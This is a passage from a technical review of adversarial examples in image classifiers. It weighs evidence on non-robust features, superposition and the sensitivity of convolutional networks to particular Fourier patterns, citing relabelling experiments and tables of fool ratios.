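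In the next-class set, the same leakage cannot help. With these two classes, every cat would have the label "dog" and a value of 0.9, and every dog would have the label "cat" and a value of −0.9. A network that used this feature would learn the rule backwards and do worse on ordinary pictures. Engstrom and colleagues say they designed the next-class set partly for this reason. The control with the robust model is consistent with both parts of the argument, since its random-target version gave 25.2%, well above guessing, and its next-class version gave 5.8%. The 63.3% is therefore too high an estimate of what imperceptible patterns contribute on CIFAR-10, and the 43.7% may be too low, because the visible features favoured wrong answers.

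*Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data* (Wallace, 2019) raised a different objection. Wallace trained a network on unaltered pictures that were all mislabelled, and it still did better than guessing on ordinary test images. He considers the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues a special case of learning from another model's errors. Perhaps the new network was just copying the old one, and the perturbations played no particular role.

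Engstrom and colleagues reply that this kind of copying works only if the old model's features are useful. A moderately accurate model might label a horse on grass "frog" because it associates green backgrounds with frogs. A new network trained on that error learns the same association, which is often correct. If the association were meaningless, copying it would not help on ordinary pictures. This reply seems right, but Wallace's experiment shows that learning from wrong labels is not in itself a sign of imperceptible features, since a green background is visible. The results of Ilyas and colleagues are relevant to claim 2 because their perturbation budget is small.

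### Perturbations that teach nothing

Nakkiran accepts that ordinary attacks exploit useful features but shows that other perturbations do not. He trained one ResNet-18 to attack and ten more from different initialisations. He then searched for a perturbation that lowers the sum

L(attacked network, target class) + average of L(other network, true class)

where L is a network's error when the given class is taken as correct. The first term pushes the attacked network towards the target, while the second keeps the ten others on the right answer. The result still fooled the attacked network on about 99% of pictures. Nakkiran then tested the perturbations on a newly trained ResNet-18 that had played no part in the search, and used them to repeat the next-class experiment.

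| Budget | Kind of perturbation | New ResNet-18 also outputs the target | Retrained network, true labels | Retrained network, shifted labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 per value | Ordinary | 52.1% | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| 8/255 per value | Non-transferring | 0.8% | 2.5% | 75.9% |
| L2 of 2.5 | Ordinary | 82.5% | 33.2% | 27.3% |
| L2 of 2.5 | Non-transferring | 1.7% | 2.8% | 70.8% |

Networks trained on the non-transferring perturbations learned only to give the visible objects their shifted labels. Nakkiran calls such perturbations bugs because they exploit a peculiarity of one classifier and carry no information about the class. He argues that they are abundant, and that whether an adversarial example is a bug or a feature depends on how one searches for it.

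Nakkiran also built a task in which he considers every adversarial example a bug. The pictures are all black or all white with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. A weighted sum of the pixels could classify the pictures correctly even if an adversary changed every value by 0.9, on a scale where black is −1 and white is 1. But after a ResNet-18 had learned 10,000 of them almost perfectly, including the wrong labels, a change of 0.01 was enough to flip nearly all its answers on test pictures. When Nakkiran stopped training after one pass through the data, the network was robust. With further training, it became fragile by memorising the mislabelled pictures, which forced it to separate almost identical pictures.

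Engstrom and colleagues reply that fixing bugs will not eliminate adversarial examples while useful non-robust features remain, and that they never claimed all adversarial examples come from such features. They also note that Nakkiran's perturbations do not transfer between models and that classifiers trained on them do not learn to classify ordinary images, which is what one would expect if ordinary perturbations transfer because of the information in them.

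Their reply cites the 43.7% and 16.2% as evidence that networks trained on the next-class set prefer the non-robust rule to the visible one. But this preference didn't always appear when Nakkiran repeated the experiment with ordinary perturbations. When the perturbations were limited to 8/255 per value, the network followed the visible objects more often (40.4%) than the perturbations (23.7%). An accuracy of 23.7% is still well above guessing, so the perturbations do carry information about the class, but how readily a network uses it depends on the attack.

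### Measuring the share of bugs

How many ordinary adversarial examples are bugs? *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* proposes a way to count them. For each network under attack, the researchers trained four more with the same architecture and training procedure but different initialisations, and averaged the class probabilities that these four gave. They then measured how much the perturbation changes this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Finally, they divided by the typical distance between two unaltered pictures from the original and target classes:

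score = (distance between the original and perturbed picture) / (typical distance between pictures of the two classes)

A score near 1 means the perturbation changed the other networks' outputs about as much as replacing the picture with one from the target class would. A score near 0 means it hardly changed them, and the researchers call such an example an adversarial bug. The table gives the percentage of successful perturbations that scored below 0.10 for ResNet-50s trained on CIFAR-10.

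| Budget per value | Standard model | Model trained with SAM | Robust model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/255 | 64.3% | 27.8% | not reported |
| 3/255 | 39.6% | 16.2% | not reported |
| 5/255 | 14.5% | 3.8% | 42.8% |
| 8/255 | 0.2% | 0.2% | 36.6% |
| 16/255 | not reported | not reported | 24.5% |
| 32/255 | not reported | not reported | 3.5% |

On a standard model, bugs are common at the smallest budget and almost absent at 8/255, which researchers often use. Most attacks fail at the smallest budget, where the standard model still classified 66.5% of pictures correctly. A classifier seems to have some weak spots very close to certain pictures, while changing a feature that other networks share seems to take a somewhat larger perturbation. The score measures only the total effect on the other networks, so a perturbation that changes a shared feature at 8/255 might also exploit a bug.

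Two further results suggest that bugs and features differ in kind, rather than being two ends of an arbitrary scale. In the first, the researchers applied random crops, small rotations, flips and colour changes to adversarial images made with a budget of 16/255. Ordinary adversarial images kept the target label 95.1% of the time. Those made by Nakkiran's method kept it only 3.9% of the time, and the attacked network returned to the correct label for 85.7% of them.

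The other result comes from sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), a training method that looks for weights that can change slightly without raising the error much. SAM greatly reduced the share of bugs, as the table shows, but did not make the shared features more robust. With or without SAM, an adversary could alter them with an average change per value of 0.013 of the full range, compared with 0.051 after adversarial training. If all adversarial examples had the same cause, SAM would probably have affected both kinds.

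The same researchers also repeated the relabelling experiments. Networks trained on the random-target and next-class sets scored 62.0% and 33.4% on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures. With perturbations made by Nakkiran's method, the scores fell to 11.3% and 7.8%, so those perturbations apparently contained almost nothing for a network to learn. The 11.3% is the stronger evidence, because the visible objects in a random-target set are nearly useless for predicting the label and so could not have kept the network from learning whatever the perturbations contained.

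The numbers in the table cannot be used to show that useful imperceptible features are common to all training runs rather than model-specific, because the method assumes from the start that they are. It treats a perturbation as a change to a real feature of the data only if it affects networks with other initialisations, so a useful feature that only one run had found would count as a bug. The researchers justify this assumption by citing evidence that different runs of the same architecture end up with similar decision boundaries, and they acknowledge that it may fail for some architectures and datasets.

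### Usefulness to other learning methods

Li and colleagues argue that a "real" feature should do more than predict labels in one kind of training. A small coloured square added to every cat picture would predict the label but carry no information about cats. They propose that a useful feature should also help networks that learn without labels.

Li and colleagues tested three such methods. Contrastive learning trains a network to respond similarly to two altered copies of the same picture and differently to other pictures. Masked image modelling trains it to fill in missing patches, and a diffusion model learns to remove noise. They trained a network by each method on inverted images like those in the first experiment, made with either a robust or a standard supervised model. They then trained a linear classifier on top of the network, using the labels, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy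 the same method reached on the original pictures. Their final score is the lowest of these ratios across the three methods and ordinary supervised training.

On CIFAR-10, the score was 0.791 for robust features and 0.307 for non-robust ones. On Tiny-ImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet with 200 classes, the scores were 0.672 and 0.134. With supervised training alone, the Tiny-ImageNet scores were much closer, at 0.880 and 0.645. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one learning method. They also found that perturbations transfer well between architectures trained with labels but poorly between learning methods, even when the architecture is the same.

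Their result does not refute claim 2, which is only that the features predict labels. It also has a simpler explanation than the absence of information. Most of what is visible in a non-robust inverted image comes from the starting picture, which is unrelated to the label. A network that learns to fill in missing patches of a frog picture benefits from representing the frog, but gains little from representing a faint trace of a ship unless it is trained with labels. Li and colleagues did not test the relabelled sets, so their experiment does not explain the 43.7% either.

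Their work adds the learning method as another reason imperceptible features can differ between networks, so two networks with the same architecture may rely on different faint patterns.

### Interference between features

A rival account explains adversarial examples without assuming that the data contain imperceptible features. In this account, a network may represent more features than a layer has dimensions. For example, the last layer before the output of a ResNet-18 has 512 units, but an ImageNet classifier has to distinguish 1,000 classes. If each feature is a direction in the space of the layer's activations, at most 512 features can be at right angles to one another. The network can represent many more if it lets them overlap slightly, which researchers call superposition. This overlap does little harm on ordinary pictures, because only a few features are present in any one of them.

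The cost becomes clear when the network reads off one feature. Suppose each feature i has a strength aᵢ and a direction vᵢ of length 1. The value that the network reads for feature j is then

aⱼ + Σ aᵢ·(vᵢ · vⱼ), summed over all the other features i

The first term is the feature itself. The second is interference from other features, each weighted by how much its direction overlaps with that of feature j. Suppose 100 features each have an overlap of 0.1 with the direction for "ears". An adversary who raises each of them by 0.1 adds 100 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 1 to the reading for ears, as much as a fully visible pair of ears would, even though the change looks nothing like an ear. The perturbation looks like noise because it mixes small amounts of many unrelated features.

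On this account, vulnerability could differ between training runs. Which features overlap depends on how the network arranged them, and two runs with different initialisations might arrange the same features differently. Both networks could then use only semantic features and still have different weak directions, none of which carries information about the class. In that case, claims 1 and 2 would be false in their intended sense, although each network would still respond to imperceptible patterns in its own way.

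*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) introduced the idea with very small networks. The networks became more vulnerable to adversarial attack as they stored more features per dimension, but the paper is tentative about how far this explains adversarial examples in practice. Gorton and Lewis (2025) make a stronger case in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. They trained small networks to compress 100 features into 20 units and then recover them. Making the features rarer led the networks to store more of them in superposition, which generally made the networks more vulnerable. Adversarial training reduced superposition. Average interference in a non-robust network was about twice that in a robust one.

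Gorton and Lewis then examined ResNet-18s trained on ImageNet against attacks of different sizes. No one can directly count the features in such a network, so they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activations using a small number of active directions. The autoencoders were more accurate on more robust networks, which suggests that those networks have less superposition. A strong attack also raised the average number of active directions in the last stage of the network from about 126 to 351.

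These results fit the superposition account and the account of Ilyas and colleagues about equally well. Adversarial training discourages a network from using non-robust features. A network that has dropped them has fewer features to store, so its activations should be easier to rebuild, whether or not interference caused the original vulnerability. Gorton and Lewis acknowledge that they had no way to change superposition directly in a real network and that there may be other causes.

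Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) tested whether the arrangement is specific to each run in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. In their artificial task, each input number is evidence for one class, and the correct answer is the class with the most evidence, so they could recalculate the correct answer after every perturbation. When a network had as many dimensions as classes, 1,000 attempts at each perturbation budget produced no adversarial examples. When it had fewer dimensions, attacks succeeded, and their direction closely matched the one predicted from the overlaps, with a cosine similarity of 0.92 to 0.97 (1 would be a perfect match).

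How often attacks transferred between runs depended on how the inputs were correlated. When the inputs varied independently, each run arranged its features differently and only 5% of attacks transferred. When certain pairs of inputs tended to occur together, 33% transferred. When all the inputs followed one overall pattern of correlation, different runs arrived at nearly the same arrangement and 98% transferred. A network performs best when features that often occur together don't interfere with each other, so strong correlations leave it few good arrangements. Rotating a whole arrangement makes no difference, because the overlaps between features stay the same. Superposition should therefore lead to run-specific weaknesses only where the data allow many good arrangements.

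Training on photographs seems to strongly constrain how a network's representations overlap, at least for whole classes. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers on four sets of photographs, with five initialisations each, and forced the activations through a narrow layer just before the output. The pattern of overlaps between classes was very similar across runs, with correlations between 0.80 and 0.99, and similar classes such as cat and dog lay close together. This counts against run-specific interference, but only in the final layer, because two networks can have the same overlap between "cat" and "dog" and still respond to different patterns of pixels.

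The same experiments suggest that interference between classes explains little about ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. When the transformers had to represent ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps between classes predicted how an attack on one class would affect the others (correlation 0.89), but these networks were only 58.7% accurate. With ten dimensions the correlation was 0.16. With no narrow layer and the weakest weight decay (a penalty on large weights) tested, it was 0.14. Stronger weight decay, which makes a network use fewer dimensions, raised it to 0.79. Stevinson and colleagues conclude that superposition is sufficient to cause vulnerability but not necessary. Earlier layers may behave differently, since they probably store many more features than there are classes.

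The relabelled datasets are also difficult to explain by interference alone. If a perturbation towards "deer" contained only an arbitrary mixture that happened to interfere with one network's deer feature, a new network could learn to recognise that mixture, but this would not help it find deer in ordinary pictures. Gorton and Lewis suggest that the perturbations contain interfering combinations of features that are useful in themselves. They do not test this, and by suggesting it they accept most of claim 2. On their view, the perturbations carry real information about the class, and the remaining disagreement is whether that information consists of separate imperceptible features or faint pieces of visible ones.

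### How much of the second claim survives

Claim 2 holds for standard networks on CIFAR-10 in the limited sense that some non-robust features predict the class of new pictures. The best evidence is the next-class experiment, in which networks scored 43.7% in the original study and 33.4% in the 2026 repetition, even though the visible evidence pointed to the wrong class. Neither leakage nor arbitrary interference explains these scores. The evidence that the patterns are imperceptible is mainly the small perturbation budget and the researchers' own inspection of the pictures, as they did not test viewers.

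The experiments do not show that networks need these features. Adversarial training, which discourages their use, lowered accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures only from 95.25% to 90.83%. So the visible features are enough for most pictures, and the imperceptible ones mostly provide the same information.

Claim 2 is also in tension with the idea that imperceptible features are run-specific. Every experiment showing that these patterns carry useful information does so by having a second network learn from them, so it can detect only features that more than one network can use. No other network has learned anything from the perturbations that affect a single network. These perturbations may be bugs, or they may involve useful features that other runs rarely find. One could test this by measuring how strongly a single network responds to such a pattern in unaltered pictures and checking whether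 that response predicts the correct label.

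## Why convolutional networks are sensitive to particular wave patterns

Claim 3 would be easiest to defend if a network's design alone predicted which faint patterns it reacts to. Tsuzuku and Sato provide part of such a prediction for convolutional networks. They start from Goodfellow and colleagues' idea that a deep network behaves roughly like a weighted sum of pixel values. They prove that if a convolutional network were exactly linear, the small change that would affect it most would be a single Fourier pattern or a mixture of a few. The proof holds for any weights, so it covers every such network, whatever its training data or initialisation.

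### What a convolution does to a wave

The argument is simplest for a row of n pixels that closes into a ring, so that the last pixel's right-hand neighbour is the first. A filter with weights K₀, K₁, K₂ and so on slides round the ring and computes, at each pixel j,

y(j) = K₀·x(j) + K₁·x(j+1) + K₂·x(j+2) + …

Now let the input be a wave that completes u full cycles around the ring. Moving one pixel along the wave always advances it by the same fraction of a cycle. In complex notation, x(j) = ω^(uj) with ω = e^(2πi/n), and moving one pixel along multiplies the value by ω^u. Substituting this into the formula gives

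y(j) = ω^(uj) · ( K₀ + K₁·ω^u + K₂·ω^(2u) + … )

The bracket does not contain j, so it has the same value at every pixel. The output is therefore the input wave multiplied by one number. This can strengthen, weaken or shift the wave, but it cannot change its frequency. The size of that number is the filter's gain at that frequency.

For example, applying the filter (1, −1) to a ring of four pixels subtracts from each pixel its right-hand neighbour. A pattern's strength here is the square root of the sum of its squared values, and the gain is the output's strength divided by the input's.

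| Input pattern | Output | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0, 0) | 0 |
| (1, 0, −1, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) | √2 |
| (1, −1, 1, −1) | (2, −2, 2, −2) | 2 |
| (0, 1, 0, −1) | (−1, 1, 1, −1) | √2 |

The output (1, 1, −1, −1) is the same wave as the input, but √2 times as strong and shifted by half a pixel, so it looks different.

Any input is a sum of waves, and waves of different frequencies are at right angles to one another, so their squared strengths add up:

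(output strength)² = sum over all waves of gain² × (strength of that wave in the input)²

An adversary with a fixed total budget therefore has the most effect by putting all of it into the wave with the highest gain. Changing a single pixel has less effect because it spreads the budget equally across all frequencies. In the example, its gain is √2, compared with 2 for the alternating pattern.

Stacking layers makes the differences in gain larger, because each layer preserves a wave's frequency and the gains multiply. After ten layers with the filter (1, −1), the gains are 0, 32, 1,024 and 32. The theorem doesn't determine which wave is amplified most, because that depends on the weights learned in training. If the second layer instead has the filter (1, 1), whose gains are 2, √2, 0 and √2, the combined gains after two layers are 0, 2, 0 and 2, and the alternating pattern no longer has any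 effect. Two networks of the same design could therefore, in principle, be most sensitive to different waves.

*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi, Gupta and Long, 2018) proves the corresponding result for real layers, which are two-dimensional and have many channels (parallel grids of numbers, such as the three colours of the input). Each frequency has a small matrix instead of a single gain. The matrix records how strongly a wave of that frequency passes from each input channel to each output channel, and the layer does not mix frequencies. The most sensitive direction is still a single wave, in a particular combination of input channels.

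### From the linear argument to real networks

The argument still holds for networks with two common components, skip connections and normalisation layers. A skip connection adds a layer's input to its output, which adds 1 to the bracket in the formula. In the four-pixel example, this changes the gains from 0, √2, 2 and √2 to 1, √5, 3 and √5, so the uniform pattern now gets through, but each wave remains separate. After training, normalisation layers only multiply each channel by a fixed number.

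Striding does mix frequencies. A layer with a stride of 2 keeps only every second pixel in each direction. If it keeps only the first and third pixels of the ring, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (1, −1, 1, −1) both become (1, 1), and no later layer can distinguish them. Tsuzuku and Sato prove that the most sensitive direction of a layer with stride s is a mixture of up to s² waves that merge in this way. That is up to four waves for a single layer with a stride of 2. However, ResNet-50 shrinks a picture from 224 pixels across to 7, a factor of 32, so up to 1,024 waves can merge over the whole network. The linear argument on its own is therefore much less specific for a deep ImageNet network than for one layer.

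The edges of the picture cause a smaller error. Real networks usually surround the picture with zeros instead of wrapping it round, so the Fourier result is no longer exact, as *Efficient Bound of Lipschitz Constant for Convolutional Layers by Gram Iteration* (2023) notes. *Spectral Norm of Convolutional Layers with Circular and Zero Paddings* (Delattre, Barthélemy and Allauzen, 2024) gives a limit on this error. For one 3 by 3 filter on a 224-pixel picture, the largest gain with zeros at the edges can exceed the largest wrap-around gain by at most about half a percent. Deep in a network, where the grid may be only 7 pixels across, the limit rises to 18%.

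The most serious gap is the activation function between layers. The usual one, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. It turns the wave (1, 0, −1, 0) into (1, 0, 0, 0), which equals

¼·(1, 1, 1, 1) + ½·(1, 0, −1, 0) + ¼·(1, −1, 1, −1)

A nonlinear activation can turn a single input frequency into several, so the gains of successive layers no longer simply multiply. Max-pooling has a similar effect. Tsuzuku and Sato accept that the linear approximation may be poor for deep networks, and use it only as a reason to expect that waves will disturb these networks.

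### Testing every frequency

To check, Tsuzuku and Sato measured the fool ratio for every frequency, which requires only the network's answers, not its weights. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a version with 100 classes), with a budget of 10/255, some waves changed nearly 90% and 99% of the answers of VGG and Wide ResNet, a ResNet with more channels per layer. They count hundreds of waves, all at right angles to one another, to which networks are sensitive. On ImageNet, the networks were sensitive to low and middle frequencies and tolerated the highest ones relatively well.

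Two comparisons bear on whether convolution is responsible. The first raised one pixel to full brightness instead of adding a wave, and the fool ratio was almost zero throughout. The comparison was reasonably fair because the two changes are similar in size. A wave of height 10/255 spread over a 32 by 32 picture has a total strength of about 0.9 in each colour channel, while raising one pixel to full brightness has a strength of at most 1, and often about half that.

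The second comparison used a fully connected network with two hidden layers of 1,000 units, whose design gives waves no special role. Trained on the same datasets, it mostly had no sensitive frequencies. If the images alone caused the sensitivity, this network should have had it too. But it also had far fewer layers than most of the convolutional networks, so the comparison does not separate the effect of convolution from that of depth.

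Tsuzuku and Sato then chose the most effective wave for each combination of network and dataset and compared it with random noise under the same limit of 10/255 per value. The table gives the fool ratios.

| Dataset and perturbation | LeNet | Wide ResNet | VGG | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, random noise | 5.0% | 8.1% | 6.8% | 5.4% |
| CIFAR-10, best wave | 63.3% | 82.3% | 72.2% | 50.7% |
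| CIFAR-100, random noise | 13.0% | 26.4% | 25.9% | 22.5% |
| CIFAR-100, best wave | 83.4% | 93.7% | 95.8% | 72.3% |

They attribute the lower figures for LeNet (a small early convolutional network) and DenseNet to max-pooling. The waves were grey, with the same values in all three colour channels. The theory allows any blend of colours, so a coloured wave might do better.

*Sensitivity of Deep Convolutional Networks to Gabor Noise* (Co, Muñoz-González and Lupu, 2019) tested 1,000 striped patterns with random settings on ImageNet networks, changing each pixel by at most about 12/255 of its range. Each pattern consisted of many small patches of stripes with one width and one direction. On VGG-19, the median pattern changed 55.5% of answers, while the median noise sample changed 21.0%. The paper compared medians because comparing the best of many patterns with ordinary noise could exaggerate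 the difference. Choosing the best noise sample would have raised the noise result very little, since the middle half of the samples changed between 20.8% and 21.3% of answers.

However, convolution alone does not make a network fragile. When Tsuzuku and Sato allowed perturbations of up to 30/255 on the handwritten digits of MNIST, the most effective wave changed at most 0.4% of the answers of LeNet, VGG and DenseNet. It changed 90.2% of Wide ResNet's answers, but random noise changed 55.8% of them. They suspect that networks learn the true signal better on MNIST because the digits are so uniform and easy. On photographs of house numbers, the most effective wave changed between 50.5% and 90.8% of the answers of three networks and none of VGG's. VGG's result may not show resistance to waves, since a network that had failed to train and gave every picture the same label would also score zero.

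Wave patterns also appeared in perturbations made by other methods. The one-step method that made the panda's speckle produced perturbations concentrated at the frequencies where each network was most sensitive. Universal perturbations from earlier research on six ImageNet networks were strongest at low and middle frequencies, much like the sensitivities found in the wave test.

An attack fitted to each picture is less restricted to particular frequencies than a fixed wave is. *Same Answer, Different Representations* (2026) tested attacks on vision-language models, which answer questions about pictures, and confined each perturbation to one frequency band. At a perturbation size of 8/255, low-frequency attacks succeeded on 79% of 400 samples and high-frequency attacks on 82%. A map of sensitivity to fixed waves therefore does not show everything that can fool a model.

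### One wave for four architectures

On ImageNet, Tsuzuku and Sato chose the single wave with the highest average fool ratio across the four architectures and used it for all networks and all pictures.

| Perturbation | GoogLeNet | ResNet-50 | VGG-16 | DenseNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise, 20/255 | 14.9% | 16.1% | 19.7% | 16.7% |
| One fixed wave, 10/255 | 34.6% | 38.7% | 49.7% | 36.8% |
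| One fixed wave, 20/255 | 62.3% | 68.5% | 76.3% | 63.5% |
| Best earlier universal perturbation, 10/255 | 45.5% | 49.7% | 64.8% | 56.0% |

The last row shows the most effective universal perturbation that earlier researchers had computed by optimisation for each architecture. A wave described by two whole numbers was between two thirds and almost four fifths as effective.

This counts against the wider hypothesis. The four networks differ in their layers, connections and trained weights, yet all four react strongly to the same faint stripes. At least this part of their sensitivity is therefore not specific to one training run or one convolutional design. It could still be specific to convolution, a much broader category than a single architecture. But because the researchers chose the wave for its average effect on these four networks, the result shows only that a strong shared direction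 exists, and gives little evidence of how many other directions each network has of its own.

The random patterns of Co and colleagues give a rough idea of how much of this sensitivity networks share. The effects of the 1,000 patterns correlated at 0.74 or higher between any two of Inception v3 (a later version of GoogLeNet), ResNet-50 and VGG-19. The ten patterns that affected VGG-19 most changed 69.7% to 71.4% of its answers, 50.7% to 53.4% of ResNet-50's and 37.9% to 39.4% of Inception's. All ten were among the strongest quarter of patterns for each network.

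At a correlation of 0.74, a pattern's effect on one network leaves up to 45% of the variation in its effect on another unexplained, even though the patterns differ only in the width, direction and patchiness of their stripes. Sampling error is probably a small part of this, since there were 5,000 test pictures. The rest may well include model-specific sensitivity, but the experiment used only one trained network per architecture, so it cannot separate the effect of architecture from that of initialisation. The ranking of the networks by sensitivity also depended on the perturbation. ResNet-50 was more sensitive than VGG-19 to random noise but less sensitive to stripes.

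An earlier study by the same group, *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (2018), found that striped patterns still had some effect on a network trained on adversarial images. Low-frequency patterns worked best against that network.

### Disturbance, evidence and prediction

A fool ratio records that answers changed, not why. A pattern can do three different things, and the hypothesis about imperceptible features needs the second and third:

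- It can disturb the network, so that activations change and the old answer is lost, without pointing to any class.
- The network can use it as evidence, so that adding more of the pattern raises the score of a particular class.
- It can predict the class, so that in unaltered photographs the pattern really does occur more often or more strongly with one class than with others.

The linear argument concerns only how much a wave changes the activations. A high gain means that this change is large, but it doesn't imply that the change favours a class, let alone that pictures of that class contain the wave.

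Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) argue in *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?* that all three go together in practice. For each class, they looked for directions along which the boundary between that class and the others curves most sharply, averaged over many pictures. In a CIFAR-10 network, one such direction was a mild diamond-shaped striping, and adding it to a picture of a deer changed the network's answer to "frog". The "frog" score rose in nearly the same way whatever the starting picture, which is how evidence for a class should behave. It also rose when they subtracted the stripes. In a linear network, subtracting them would have lowered the score, so this network seems to respond to the presence of the stripes rather than the exact positions of the light and dark bands.

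One test of whether these directions also predict the class kept only the part of each test picture that lies along the most curved directions. In many cases, a fairly small number of these directions was enough to preserve most of the network's accuracy, whereas the same number of flat directions was not. The network therefore relies on the directions it is sensitive to when it classifies new, unaltered pictures.

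This does not show that the useful part is imperceptible. Jetley and colleagues observe that attacks work best within the sets of directions that also capture the object's recognisable appearance. A low-frequency wave contributes to both the outline of a real frog and a perturbation, so keeping the sensitive directions also keeps visible evidence. Their claim that robustness must reduce accuracy has the same problem. When they shrank ImageNet pictures from 227 pixels to 100 and enlarged them again, AlexNet's accuracy fell from 57.75% to 48.10%, but shrinking a picture also blurs details that people use.

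*Understanding Adversarial Examples from the Mutual Influence of Images and Perturbations* (Zhang, Benz and colleagues, 2020) tested the second property by comparing VGG-19's full list of class scores for a perturbation alone, a picture alone and the two together. With a universal perturbation designed to produce the answer "sea lion", the combined scores closely followed those for the perturbation and had almost no correlation with those for the picture, which acted like background noise. A universal perturbation with no chosen target also influenced the combined scores more than the picture did, but by a smaller margin.

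By contrast, ordinary perturbations, each computed for one picture, produced scores on their own that had little relation to the combined result. The picture still had more influence on that result than the perturbation did, yet the network gave the wrong answer. Zhang and colleagues conclude that universal perturbations are features by themselves, while ordinary ones form features only in combination with their picture. *Democratic Training Against Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2025) supports the claim about universal perturbations. It found that they made networks more certain of the class at earlier layers, which suggests that they provide strong evidence for a class rather than just confusing the network.

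Park, Wei and colleagues (2021), in *On Distinctive Properties of Universal Perturbations*, found that this strong evidence carries little information about real pictures. They repeated the random-target experiment of Ilyas and colleagues, in which a new network trains on perturbed pictures whose labels match only the perturbation. One version used ordinary perturbations and the other universal ones. They used CIFAR-10 and a balanced ten-class set drawn from 60 ImageNet classes. The table gives the new network's accuracy on unaltered pictures, where guessing would score 10%.

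| Dataset and budget | Ordinary perturbations | Universal perturbations |
|---|---|---|
| Ten-class ImageNet, L2 of 6 | 74.5% | 23.2% |
| Ten-class ImageNet, 8/255 per value | 78.7% | 26.5% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 1 | 64.3% | 23.3% |

Part of this gap could come from the set-up. A universal perturbation appears on many training pictures, so a network might memorise that pattern instead of learning anything that applies to real birds or trucks. Park and colleagues checked this by using more distinct universal perturbations. Accuracy rose only marginally, but the test was limited because perturbations for the same class tended to look alike. Better evidence comes from varying how many pictures each perturbation had to work on. Accuracy fell from 74.5% for one picture to 57.1% for two, 34.3% for 16 and 19.1% for 256. Memorisation is unlikely to explain the drop at two pictures, because the network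 still had thousands of different patterns to learn from. Splitting the budget between two pictures doesn't explain it either, because halving the budget for single pictures gave 76.6%.

A small amount of information probably remains. The new network still scored up to 19.1% in the next-class version of the experiment, where leaked visible features cannot help.

People can also make more sense of universal perturbations than of ordinary ones. When magnified, many contain recognisable parts of the target class, such as a bird's head, and the patches that look most like the target are also the most effective. Universal perturbations still work after being shifted by many pixels, whereas ordinary ones do no better than chance after a shift of more than eight. They did not fool a robust model, even at greater strength. So a perturbation can look like a class and count as evidence for it, yet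 be weak at predicting that class on new pictures. These perturbations came from optimisation and are not pure waves, so the result does not establish how well the waves studied by Tsuzuku and Sato predict classes. But it removes any reason to assume that a large fool ratio implies a useful feature.

How well perturbations transfer between models also depends on what counts as success. The fixed wave disturbed four architectures, but any change in a network's answer counted. Park and colleagues required a second network to give the chosen target class. By that measure, universal perturbations transferred less well than ordinary ones, both to a ResNet-18 with a new initialisation and to VGG-16. Convolutional networks may therefore be disturbed by the same perturbation even when they rely on different evidence for a particular class.

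In a further test, Park and colleagues froze all but the final layer of several trained networks, retrained that layer on the pictures with universal perturbations, and measured accuracy on ordinary pictures. The network that had produced the perturbations scored 36.9%, a ResNet-18 with another initialisation 35.0%, VGG-16 26.4% and a robust model 22.3%. The second ResNet-18 seems to have had nearly all the relevant features, so the weaker transfer to it may come from how its original final layer weighted them. VGG-16 did only slightly better than the robust model, which suggests a difference between architectures, although VGG-16's features may just be less suited to this kind of retraining.

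## How architecture decides which directions are easy to learn

Tsuzuku and Sato's linear argument explains why convolutional networks react to waves, but which waves matter most depends on the trained weights. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues found that a network's design makes some patterns much easier to learn than others, and that researchers can rank these patterns before training. They call the ranked patterns neural anisotropy directions, where "anisotropy" means variation with direction. Each direction is a fixed pattern of pixel values, such as a striped wave, and an image's value along it is how much of that pattern the image contains.

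### Datasets with a single clue

To measure these preferences, the researchers made artificial images in which one pattern gives away the class and everything else is noise:

x = ε·y·v + w

The label y is +1 or −1, v is a pattern with total strength 1, and ε sets how strongly the pattern appears. The noise w has standard deviation σ in every direction except v, where it is zero. Each image therefore contains exactly +ε or −ε of the pattern, so a sum of the pixels weighted by v classifies every image correctly.

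But the clue is very faint. The images were greyscale and 32 by 32 pixels, with ε = 1 and σ = 3. A wave of total strength 1 changes each pixel by at most about 0.04, while the noise typically changes it by about 3. With only 10,000 training images, a large network can fit the labels in many ways, including by memorising the noise.

The researchers made one such dataset for each Fourier pattern, trained several networks on each and tested them on 10,000 new images. LeNet, VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 each did well at some frequencies and badly at others, and the frequencies differed between designs. All but LeNet classified nearly every training image correctly, so the other networks' poor results came from learning something that didn't carry over to new images. DenseNet-121, a very large network, generalised at only a few frequencies, while logistic regression, which is only a weighted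 sum of pixels, generalised perfectly at all of them.

The choice of Fourier patterns mattered. When v was a random pattern instead, a network's accuracy was about the same on most of the datasets, because a random pattern contains a little of every wave and so hides the differences between waves.

Noise also made the differences easier to see. Without it, VGG, ResNet-18 and DenseNet-121 generalised properly, but LeNet failed at a few frequencies. With a little noise (σ = 0.5), training took much longer at some frequencies than at others.

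Removing every pooling layer made accuracy roughly equal across frequencies. Test accuracy improved even though removing pooling increases a network's capacity, which counts against the idea that the networks failed because they were too large for such a simple task.

### How pooling hides a clue

Suppose average pooling reduces a row of 128 points to 32 values by averaging groups of four. Let the index ℓ of a wave be the number of cycles it completes along the row. After pooling, waves whose indices differ by 32 become indistinguishable, as they do in a layer with a stride. If the clue is the wave with index 16, pooling mixes it with noise from the waves with indices 48, 80 and 112.

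Averaging also weakens each wave by a gain m̂(ℓ) before the waves merge. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues derive the best accuracy that any classifier could reach if it saw only the pooled values:

accuracy = 1 − Q( (√2·ε / 2σ) · γ(ℓ) )

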